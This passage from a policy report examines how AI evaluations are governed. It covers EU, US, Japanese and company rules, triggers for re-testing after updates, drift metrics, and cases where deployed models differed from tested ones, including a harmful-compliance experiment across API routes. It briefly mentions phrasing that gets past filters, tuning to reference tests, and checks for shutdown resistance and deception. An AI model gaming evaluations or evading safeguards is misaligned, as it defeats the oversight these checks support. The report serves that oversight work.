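The Act also has a clearance rule for AI systems that count as "high-risk" because of their use, for example in recruitment. The provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. In many cases the provider carries out this check itself, though Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Office performs it for certain systems built on general-purpose models. The check covers the finished system in its intended use, which is much closer to what people encounter than a bare model is. However, the Union has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so the European rule that best fits the product is not yet in force.

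### The American executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3, several federal agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

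Participation is voluntary even when a model crosses this threshold. Developers may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may help choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that officials had completed the framework by its August deadline.

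The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the voluntary review scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the danger. It also contrasts the scheme with the government's separate demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

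Another weakness of the order is that Section 3 does not require the developer to release the version the government evaluated, or to tell the evaluators what it changed afterwards. The government gets access before the model is released to trusted partners, so its evaluators see the model at least one stage before the public does. Even after a thorough review, the government would have to rely on the developer's claim that the released model is the one it evaluated.

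The most detailed proposal for repair addresses a different problem, the lack of outside review. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the Director's role, since the order makes several agencies jointly responsible for the benchmark, but the Director does decide which models meet it. Liu proposes that publicly funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision. She also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

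Secrecy is useful here because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. Liu's proposal would preserve that secrecy, since these centres already do secure government work. The centres also don't depend on developers for money. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them. They could still find errors in the benchmark, but they could not tell whether a company released the model that was tested unless someone also asked them to check.

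### Evaluators who cannot require changes

Outside the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, many governments have created bodies to test AI and few have let them act on the results. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those placed an evaluation duty on the organisation that built the model. One is the EU's Article 55 and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. (The survey is a working paper and is not quite consistent on this point, since its abstract credits the European Union alone with such a duty.)

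Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. It has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. In Japan, the official responsible for AI in each ministry reports on the systems the government buys. According to the survey, neither country's evaluators can force a developer to change a model because of what they find. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the European Union has one that can act on its results.

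The tests are still useful because a developer may fix a flaw once an evaluator points it out, and a large customer can refuse to buy. Japan's procurement guideline requires companies that want to sell to the government to complete checks before release and again after a major model update. An interviewee told the researchers that Japanese companies tend to understand a ministry's guidance as an order. But if a company refuses to make a change and the government is not its customer, the evaluator has no other way to compel it.

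Australia also relies on its position as a buyer and user of AI. Thirteen of its 25 evaluation provisions come from the state of New South Wales. Agencies there must use an assessment framework that includes checks of whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception. The national government's main AI instrument was still advisory at the time of the survey, and Australia's safety institute had no enforcement powers.

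The survey also found that most of the 136 government provisions name a type of test but not the benchmark, the threshold or the condition for failure. A developer under such a rule can truthfully report that it has evaluated its model even if no one knows what result would have counted as failing. Ninety of the provisions allow or require self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party.

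New York has instead set up its own testers. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a programme that Governor Kathy Hochul launched in November 2026. A centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists, will test advanced systems and supply evidence to public officials. It can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it will have no access to systems before release. This seriously limits its ability to prevent harm, but the scientists will presumably be testing something close to what New Yorkers use. No permission depends on their findings. From January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This will give the scientists more information but no access to unreleased models.

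### Which system each rule covers

| Rule | Result that matters | What follows | Who decides | Does it bind? | Object of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Overall judgement of risk; no fixed score | Published reasoning; a duty to delay in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with Board and trust | Voluntary; the Board can amend it | Public models and some internal ones, with their safeguards, on a stated date |
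| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | High or Critical ability | Safeguards before release, or already during development | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group | Voluntary; under revision | The model's ability, then its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Whether the model reaches a listed capability level | Go ahead if not; otherwise safeguards and a judgement of remaining risk | An internal "governance function" | Voluntary | A new model before first external release, then selected checkpoints; safeguards separately |
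| EU, models with systemic risk | No score in the Act; developers' own tiers under the Code | Duty to evaluate; supervision and fines | The developer, then the AI Office | Yes | The model |
| EU, high-risk systems | Conformity with the Act's requirements | Entry to the market | Often the provider itself | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The finished system in its intended use |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Invitation to give up to 30 days' early access | Director of the NSA | Voluntary | A model under development |
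| British AI Security Institute | No fixed score | Published findings | The Institute | No power over developers | Models that companies submit |
| Japanese procurement guideline | Results of procurement checks | Sale to the government | The government as buyer | Only on suppliers | The product on offer |
| New York's testing programme | No fixed score | Evidence for officials | A state research centre | No power over release | What companies make public |

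These rules would each apply differently to Heron. Google DeepMind's policy requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. At the end of a later round of post-training, the company may test the model again to see whether it has improved enough to need another full assessment. The company also tries to give the model suitable tools and extra computation during the tests, so that the result covers products that people will probably build on it. Under this policy, a low result in May would clear Heron, and the June training would at least give the company reason to consider a new assessment.

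Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the company's models and safeguards as of a date up to 30 days before publication. They are published on a schedule rather than with each new model, so the June version of Heron could reach the public between two reports. Anthropic would have to publish a separate analysis if it judged the new version significantly more capable than any model whose risks it had already analysed. If it changed a safeguard instead, the policy would require it to report any noteworthy departure from the practices it had described, generally in a later Risk Report, so users might learn about the change months after it affected them.

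No biology score, however high, would bring Heron under the executive order, because the federal benchmark measures only cyber abilities. In Europe, the laboratory would have to evaluate Heron if the model carried systemic risk. A company that later built a recruitment tool on Heron would have to assess that tool separately once the high-risk duties applied. Under the two company policies and the executive order, it would be up to the laboratory to establish that the system it was serving in June matched the one that produced the May result, and none of the three provides for an outsider to check.

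## Which changes make it a different system that needs a new evaluation?

Between May and June, Heron's laboratory trained the model for another month, rewrote its system prompt and added a filter. Most people would call those real changes. But developers also make much smaller ones, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt, and nobody could repeat every evaluation after each of them. A rule that relies on evaluations therefore needs a standard for when two versions count as the same system. It also needs triggers, which are events that require the developer to check whether an old result still holds.

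### Four standards of sameness

The simplest standard is to require a new evaluation whenever the weights change, which a developer can check by comparing two files. This is too strict if the laboratory briefly retrains Heron to write dates in the right format, since that gives nobody new help with a pathogen. The standard also misses relevant changes outside the weights, such as switching off a filter or connecting Heron to software that operates laboratory equipment.

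A stricter standard is an identical configuration, in which every part of the served system is unchanged. Taken literally, this is too strict, because system prompts often include the current date, which would make Heron a new system every day. It can also be too loose, because conditions outside the system change. Someone may discover a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter, and the web pages that Heron's search tool reads are different every day. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's framework as treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because prompting methods and tools keep improving.

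A third approach compares only behaviour, and treats two versions as the same system if statistical tests cannot tell their answers apart. An update that made Heron write shorter sentences would fail this standard, even if its knowledge of biology had not improved. The standard is also too loose when the difference is rare. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for authorising AI systems, calculates that 299 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials. Similarly, if the May and June versions of Heron have matching outcomes on 299 requests, they may still differ on almost one request in a hundred. The comparison would almost certainly miss a dangerous answer that appears only when someone writes in Morse code.

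Under the last standard, a new version needs a new evaluation unless it preserves every property on which the safety claim depends. This can be too strict. Suppose the laboratory claims that Heron cannot substantially help a novice make a weapon because Heron lacks the necessary knowledge and the filter stops most questions about pathogens. If the filter gets weaker but Heron still lacks the knowledge, the claim still holds, yet the standard requires a new evaluation. The standard is too loose if the list of properties is incomplete. Heron cannot interpret photographs in May, so nobody thinks to list that inability as a safeguard. A later update lets a novice photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Heron can now give the novice more help, but the standard does not require a new evaluation because every listed property is intact.

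Preserving the relevant properties is still the right standard in principle, because it is the only one of the four that refers to the safety claim. The others are useful as shortcuts. If the configuration is identical, the developer only has to check whether the conditions of use have changed. If a broad comparison finds no difference in behaviour, that is some evidence that the system still has the listed properties, and perhaps the unlisted ones too.

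### One change can affect two findings differently

Suppose that in May the laboratory also sent 1,000 harmful requests to the complete served system, which refused 990 of them. The ability test, on which Heron answered 31 questions correctly, used the model without any filters. June's new filter doesn't change the weights, so it gives no reason to doubt the score of 31, but it does give a reason to doubt the figure of 990, which measured the weights and safeguards together. The laboratory would expect the new filter to raise that figure. That prediction could be wrong, for example if its engineers relaxed the model's own refusal training because the filter seemed to do the same job.

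Another month of scientific training puts both findings in doubt. Other changes mainly affect one. If the laboratory starts sending easy questions to a smaller model that knows less biology, the score of 31 is probably still an upper limit on ability, but the smaller model may refuse less reliably. If the laboratory gives Heron ten times as much computation to think about each answer, the ability score is the finding most in doubt, even though the weights and filters are the same.

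A finding that a system can't do something could be invalidated mostly by changes that make the system more capable, such as further training, new tools or more computation, while almost any change could invalidate a finding about what it refuses to do. A laboratory that updates its filters every week and its weights twice a year needs to test the two on separate schedules.

### Model, system and surface

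*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes by where they occur. At the *model layer*, a developer changes the weights through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights with less numerical precision to save memory and money). Heron's month of scientific training is a model-layer change.

At the *system layer*, the developer changes what surrounds the weights: the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, tools, routing, or the amount of computation allowed per answer. Heron's new filter and prompt are examples. At the *surface layer*, users of different products get different versions under the same name. If the laboratory updated the Heron app in June but left the May version on its API, a researcher who tested the API would learn little about what app users were getting. Switching models mid-conversation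 also counts as a surface change.

Abraham and Bucknall observe that current obligations attach mainly to the model layer, although many changes after release happen at the system layer. Focusing on the model makes some sense, since a change to the weights can affect any finding. But it leaves out changes that can invalidate a finding about safeguards within hours. It also leaves out surface changes, which may not alter any version of the system but change which version a person is using, and so whether a result applies to that person.

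### What can trigger a new evaluation

Some triggers are based on the amount of training, like the fourfold increase in effective compute that Anthropic used until February 2026. A developer can plan for such a trigger because it knows roughly how much computation it will use. But post-training usually takes far less computation than pre-training, so a month of it would probably leave Heron well below a fourfold increase, no matter how much better it became at biology.

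A trigger based on measured ability avoids this problem, but the developer then has to test the system to find out whether it needs a new evaluation. Developers usually run a quick automated test first and do the full evaluation only if the score has changed. This is sensible if the quick test detects the same improvements as the full evaluation.

Elapsed time is a cruder trigger. Anthropic's earlier policy also required an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation, counted in calendar time because the company had no way to measure how much they added. A fixed interval leaves little room for dispute, and it accounts for developments outside the company, such as new methods of attack. But it would not trigger a new assessment if a large update were released the week after a test.

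A changed component is the easiest trigger to detect, at least for the developer, who knows when its engineers replace a filter. If it were the only trigger, it would require new evaluations constantly, because developers edit components often. A developer or an outsider can also send the same set of requests at intervals and look for *drift*, a measured change in behaviour. Drift can reveal changes that nobody intended, such as a fault in the serving software, but only if they affect the responses to those requests.

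Abraham and Bucknall combine ability, drift and components in one proposal. They want it to replace phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification", which they say rule-makers rarely tie to a clear threshold in behaviour.

Their *capability trigger* covers three events: scores on a suite of benchmarks shift past a set threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or the system gains a new dangerous ability. Any of these would require a full re-evaluation under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. It might also reopen the question of how to apply Article 25, which deals with companies that modify other companies' systems.

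Their *drift trigger* requires the developer only to update its documentation. It applies when behaviour across a large set of prompts moves beyond a calibrated threshold while the system's name stays the same. Signs would include a shift in the overall pattern of answers to fixed prompts, or a change in how reliably the system follows a required output format. Their *component trigger* applies whenever the developer changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computation budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into units for the model). The developer must log the change and disclose it within a fixed period, but does not have to test anything.

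This scheme is attractive because it requires more of the developer as the evidence of change gets stronger. The developer only has to log a new system prompt, but must run a full evaluation if the system gains a dangerous ability. The weakness is that disclosing a component change doesn't require testing for a capability change. Suppose the laboratory replaces Heron's filter with a faster one that misses half of what the old one caught. The laboratory would disclose this as a component change. The capability trigger would also apply, because refusals have changed, but only if somebody reruns the safety tests. A component change should therefore require the developer to run at least the inexpensive tests that the other triggers depend on.

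Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds to regulators and acknowledge that choosing them involves judgements about which behaviours matter. They also warn that developers may tune their systems to the reference tests while behaviour outside those tests drifts. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The scheme suits hosted systems best, because the developer controls every change to them but cannot log what others do to published weights.

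The scheme has no time-based trigger. One is worth adding, because none of the three existing triggers will fire if attackers improve while Heron and its safeguards stay the same.

### Ten small updates

Abraham and Bucknall do not give a formula for drift. The simplest measure is the share of test requests whose outcome differs between two versions, A and B:

drift(A, B) = (requests on which A and B have different outcomes) / (all test requests)

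An outcome here is a category, such as "refused" or "gave harmful help", rather than the exact wording of the answer. In *RADE*, a framework for comparing deployed language-model systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) include "update drift" among the measures they want developers to report.

Suppose Heron's laboratory must re-evaluate whenever drift exceeds 2%, and it measures drift by comparing each new version with the previous one on the 1,000 harmful requests from May, of which Heron refused 990. The first update turns ten refusals into harmful answers. Drift is 10/1,000, or 1%, so no evaluation is due. Each later update does the same with ten other requests. After ten updates, Heron refuses only 890 requests and gives harmful answers to 110, eleven times as many as in May. It now differs from the evaluated version on 10% of requests, but the laboratory never had to re-evaluate it because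 each update changed only 1%.

Ten per cent is the worst case, because later updates may reverse earlier ones. If each update flipped a random 1% of outcomes, the expected difference after ten would be about 9.1%. In the best case, the tenth version would match the first exactly. Comparisons between neighbouring versions cannot distinguish these cases.

The remedy is to compare every version with the version the laboratory evaluated. In the worst case, drift from that baseline is 1% after the first update, 2% after the second and 3% after the third, which triggers a new evaluation. If the third version passes, it becomes the new baseline. The full evaluation measures it against the safety threshold, not its predecessor, so resetting the baseline does not simply restart the same gradual drift.

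Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can give different outcomes for the same request. If Heron's outcomes differ between two runs on 3% of requests, it will exceed a 2% limit even when nothing has changed. The laboratory has to measure this variation first, and then either repeat each request many times or reduce the randomness.

A single percentage also treats all differences alike, so one new set of instructions for culturing a pathogen counts the same as one unnecessary refusal. Abbas and colleagues avoid a similar mistake in their framework by taking severe harms out of the overall score and giving each its own fixed limit. A drift rule could likewise set a 2% limit overall and allow no new answers in the most dangerous category.

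Errors in the checks also accumulate. If a developer makes ten bad updates, and each check independently has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a statistical procedure for testing whether an update has made anything worse. It spreads an error budget over successive updates so that one guarantee covers the whole chain. Each check records the tolerance, confidence level, verdict and underlying data, so an outsider can recompute the decision. The guarantee covers only the measured outcomes, so its usefulness depends on which outcomes are measured.

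### Where existing rules draw the line

The policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collected in December 2025 use most of these triggers. The table gives their terms; Anthropic's come from its July 2026 policy.

| Company | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers |
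| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one |
| Anthropic | A public model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed; otherwise a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Microsoft | Preliminary tests at least every six months, with a deeper assessment of any model that shows frontier capabilities |
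| Amazon | A major update that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities |
| Naver | Three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |

Nearly all of these clauses are triggered by increases in capability. As worded, they would often not require a developer that weakened a filter without improving the model to assess it again. OpenAI's framework is the clearest exception, because it also covers significant changes in conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or publishing its weights, that mean an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. This is close to a test of whether the relevant properties still hold, but OpenAI decides what is reasonable. The framework also covers small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which the company can discover only if it tests small updates.

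Anthropic has to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. This second requirement does not apply to temporary changes, which might include turning off a filter for a week, even though that could give an attacker enough time.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has the broadest view of which systems can share an evaluation result. If evaluators have found another organisation's model to be definitely below a danger threshold, and a G42 model scores lower than that model on relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a small developer a great deal of work, but it applies the result to a system with different weights, training and safeguards based on one comparison of benchmark scores.

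European law uses two approaches. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count. Under the Act, a system can therefore change without becoming a new one, provided somebody assessed the change beforehand. For example, Heron's customer could plan to retrain its recruitment tool regularly on new job advertisements, but that plan would not cover a switch to a model that ranks candidates differently.

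For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as the same model when its developer trains it further. June's Heron would therefore be the same model in law, and the developer's duties would continue. The guidelines' numerical threshold for modification, a third of the original training computation, is used to decide when another company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Abraham and Bucknall note that this guidance is mainly about fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the system outside the model's weights.

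The EU's Code of Practice specifies some of those continuing duties. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or the tools available to the model. They must carry out a full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". They must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is among the most capable they have on the market. This combines the property standard with regular updates, and it fits the problem best of all the rules here. Its weakness is that it usually relies on developers to notice that their own justification has failed.

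California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This requirement is only to publish, so an alarming summary would not by itself stop the release.

Japan's procurement guideline calls for a new evaluation after a major model update. This criterion is poorly suited to changes to filters or prompts, and its effect depends largely on who decides whether an update is major.

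### Lessons from medical devices and vehicles

Abraham and Bucknall cite aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices, which faced this problem earlier, as evidence that formal rules on changes can coexist with rapid technical progress. They do not claim that the risks are the same.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application if each one meets the plan's criteria. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and promise not to release any version that misses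 more strokes than the current one.

This works because the software does one task and doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke. Heron has no such fixed purpose. A plan could set criteria for the tasks its developer wants Heron to do well, but it can list only the changes someone expects, and the main worry about Heron is an ability that nobody wanted. The FDA also had the power to refuse the original device after examining it, whereas the American executive order on AI expressly avoids creating such a power.

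UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to vehicles in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. Before each update, it must determine whether the new software affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes. If the update would alter what they approved, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval. Inspectors can check an identification number that links the relevant software to its approval.

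Here the comparison fails because a car has parts. An engineer can often show that an update to the music player does not touch the code for the brakes. Heron's weights have no such compartments, so training the model to write better poetry changes some of the same numbers that it uses to answer questions about viruses. The vehicle rules transfer better to the system layer. A filter is a separate piece of software with a definite function, and a developer could give each filter, prompt and tool its own version number and its own approved range of changes. (Whether an outsider could confirm which versions a hosted system is running is a harder matter.)

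### Does frequent re-testing slow down security fixes?

A strict rule on re-evaluating changes may leave people less safe. In its 2024 plans for stronger safeguards, Anthropic described filters that it would update regularly as it discovered new methods of attack. If it could not patch a weakness immediately, it would adjust the model's prompting in the meantime. If a rule required three weeks of testing before every such change, an attack that the company already understood would keep working for three more weeks.

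Frequent deadlines can also make the tests worse. Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval in 2024 to avoid rushed elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it is. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which covers published research on AI products, not approvals, concludes that repeating a whole study after every new release would be costly, disruptive and often unnecessary. It recommends matching the effort to the type of claim and the stakes. Claims about what AI can currently do need attention after a major new model is released, while claims about underlying mechanisms often go out of date more slowly.

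A regulator could answer the objection by approving certain kinds of change in advance, as the FDA does. It could let Heron's laboratory add new attack patterns to its filter at any time, provided that the weights stay the same and the new filter still blocks everything on a fixed list that the old one blocked. The second condition is necessary because a filter retrained on new attacks may get worse at catching old ones. Srivastava writes that "every intervention is a new claim", and this applies to improvements too. Advance approval can also cover a family of models. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic envisages that a developer might submit one analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for each release.

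A developer can also repeat only the tests that a change affects. Srivastava's framework attaches to each piece of evidence a list of the components it depends on and how much it depends on them. When a component changes, the size of the change and the strength of the dependence determine what happens to the evidence. These are its default settings:

| How far the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
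|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Re-test | Evidence is invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Re-test |
| Only peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Heron's score of 31 depends critically on the weights and hardly at all on the filter. If the month of scientific training counts as a major change, the score becomes invalid, but a major change to the filter would only require a review of the score. The refusal result depends critically on both the weights and the filter. The laboratory could therefore install an urgent filter update and rerun the 1,000 harmful requests without rerunning the biology questions. If a developer lists no dependencies for a piece of evidence, any change larger than a patch requires a re-test, which gives the developer a reason to keep proper records.

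Under the framework, each result also has a review date and may have a firm expiry date, and no authorisation can outlast the firm expiry of evidence it relies on. If a change requires repeating a test, the old result can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but it cannot justify new uses or wider authority. This is the most direct answer to the objection about security fixes, because the laboratory can repair the filter today, test it next week, and keep its permission unless it misses the deadline for the re-test.

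Srivastava, an independent researcher, presents this as an unvalidated specification and describes the table's defaults as illustrative. Much would depend on who decides that a change is a patch, because a developer in a hurry has an incentive to choose that label. The table also has the same gap as the 2% limit. It treats each change separately, so a long series of patches may never require a re-test. Srivastava acknowledges this and leaves organisations to set their own limit on cumulative change.

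## How often does the system in use differ from the one tested?

Any rule about re-testing assumes that someone knows the system has changed. The developer usually does, but everyone else has little information beyond the system's name. If Heron's laboratory does not disclose which version its app runs, nobody outside can confirm that the June system matches the May one, even if it does. There is strong and fairly uniform evidence that outsiders cannot confirm a match. Evidence that tested and deployed systems differ comes from some well-documented cases and a handful of surveys that measured different things.

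### What outsiders can confirm

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of what companies disclose about changes to AI systems after release. They were looking for *silent updates*, changes that materially affect a system's behaviour and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. They used the public documents and APIs of nine developers to answer twenty-nine questions, and those of seven companies that host models to answer four further questions.

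All nine developers put a version or date in their model names, and seven publish quantitative safety metrics, such as refusal rates. Developers also offer *aliases*, short names that point to whichever version the company currently recommends. Only two publish a central list of the dated version behind each alias. None gives outsiders a way to trace an API answer to the evaluation of the version that produced it. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

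GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample, but a reader still cannot tell which dated version received the published safety scores. OpenAI's forty-page system card reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated versions offered in OpenAI's API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

Anthropic came closest to testing the system that customers use. It stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had evaluated the final released version, which customers can call by a fixed name. But some of the dangerous-ability figures in the card are the highest that any of several internal versions reached, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is cautious, because it is unlikely to understate an ability, but it leaves readers without the released version's own result. Readers must also take the company's word that the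 weights, system prompt and filters behind the fixed name are the ones it tested, because no public mechanism shows this.

People who use a chatbot know even less than API customers. Seven of the nine developers run one, and none discloses which dated version is answering. Outsiders who want to repeat a developer's tests may also be in breach of contract, since six of the nine restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. (Abraham and Bucknall count broad clauses against building competing products, which a company might or might not enforce against a safety researcher.)

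Some hosts disclose details that help link the system tested to the one in use. Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later check that the host is serving the same files. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

One person scored the companies. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so small differences between companies' scores mean little. The finding that no developer offers a traceable link is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero. They caution that a low score reflects missing public evidence and does not indicate misconduct.

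*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached a similar result for 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). To meet its full standard, a provider had to name the version it evaluated, show API users which version they were using, and explain which changes would prompt a new evaluation or narrow an earlier safety claim. No provider's public documentation did all three. The two studies probably looked at many of the same companies, so the second is more a check on the first than an independent sample.

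The ICML researchers also ran four small probes of live systems. They looked at answers that steered a user away from danger without refusing, compared endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a particular model) for DeepSeek V3, tested one deployment in different languages, and repeated fixed requests over 30 days. They found that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date, but could not attribute the variation to a cause. Some of it may not involve a mismatch between the tested and deployed systems. For example, if an unchanged system is less careful in a second language, a test in the first language did not cover the conditions of use, but the evaluator still tested the system that is in use.

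### Four cases from 2025

In a few cases the company or an evaluator has explained what changed. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation and published different weights, so the change was at the model layer. The released version later placed 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but many readers thought the released model had placed second, and the ranking's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

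OpenAI's o3 also changed between its test and its release. In December 2024, a preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. The version released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which runs the test, that this was a different model, tuned for products and run with less computation. Both the model layer and the system layer had therefore changed. ARC Prize published the new score and the explanation.

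The tested version did better than the released one in both of these cases. That is misleading as advertising, but on a test for a dangerous ability it would be the safer direction, because the public would get a weaker model than the one the evaluators cleared. For a rule about dangerous abilities, the greater risk is a released version that outperforms the tested one. No company has a commercial reason to hide that difference, but it may not occur to anyone to look for it.

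Anthropic's case was an accident. In September 2025 the company described three faults in its serving software that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two corrupted the way the system chose its next word. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and there is no sign that it meant to deceive anyone. The model's weights had not changed, but customers spent weeks using a system that differed from the one they had been promised, and Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem that users were reporting.

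*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users of the social network X. xAI blamed two of them on employees acting without authority and the third on a faulty update. In May, for example, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. Users learned of the change from Grok's behaviour before xAI explained it, and outsiders have only xAI's account of who was responsible. A few sentences of instructions changed what the public saw, without any retraining.

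These four cases became known because a ranking looked wrong, a score fell, customers complained or a chatbot caused a scandal. If a deployed system refused slightly fewer dangerous requests than the tested one, people might not notice. None of the cases involved a safety evaluation on which a release depended, so they show how a deployed system can differ from the tested one, but not how often a system has been cleared based on a safety evaluation of a different system.

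### One name, two rates of harmful answers

An experiment from June 2026 bears more directly on safety. A researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model then in preview, through Google's own API and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. The model had the same name on both. Eleven AI models graded the answers. By the median grader's count, the system behind OpenRouter gave harmful help on 57% of the requests, compared with 12% for the system behind Google's API.

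When the researcher repeated the test three days later, 36 of the 100 outcomes on the OpenRouter route changed, although the total was 57 both times on a stricter measure that counted only answers with an explicit marker of acceptance. Neither this variation nor the setup of the comparison explains the gap between the routes. In a control test that sent both copies of each request through OpenRouter, the two compliance rates were almost the same, about 19%.

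OpenRouter also returned a dated version string with its answers, the kind of label a safety report might cite. Over twelve days, five runs under the same string gave harmful compliance rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19% on the stricter measure. Each run had 100 requests, so the 38-point difference between the first and last rates has a standard error of about six points. Chance is a poor explanation for a difference that large, so something in the served system very probably changed while the label stayed the same.

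Near the end of that period, the researcher tested two routes that OpenRouter labelled as separate Google services. Both returned the same version string, but one complied with 27% of requests and the other with 2%. OpenRouter might have shifted traffic from one to the other during the month, but that alone cannot explain the earlier 57%, because neither route came near it.

One person ran the experiment, which covers one model name on one marketplace, and most of its figures rest on a single answer to each request. The route labels are OpenRouter's own, and outsiders cannot see what OpenRouter added to the requests before forwarding them. The cause could be different weights, a hidden prompt, a filter or some other setting, and Google may have done nothing unusual.

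The experiment also compared two served systems only with each other, not with the system Google had evaluated, so it cannot show which of them, if either, was the tested one. It does show that no single figure for harmful compliance could have been right for both groups of users, even though the name gave them no reason to think their systems differed.

### Resellers and hosts

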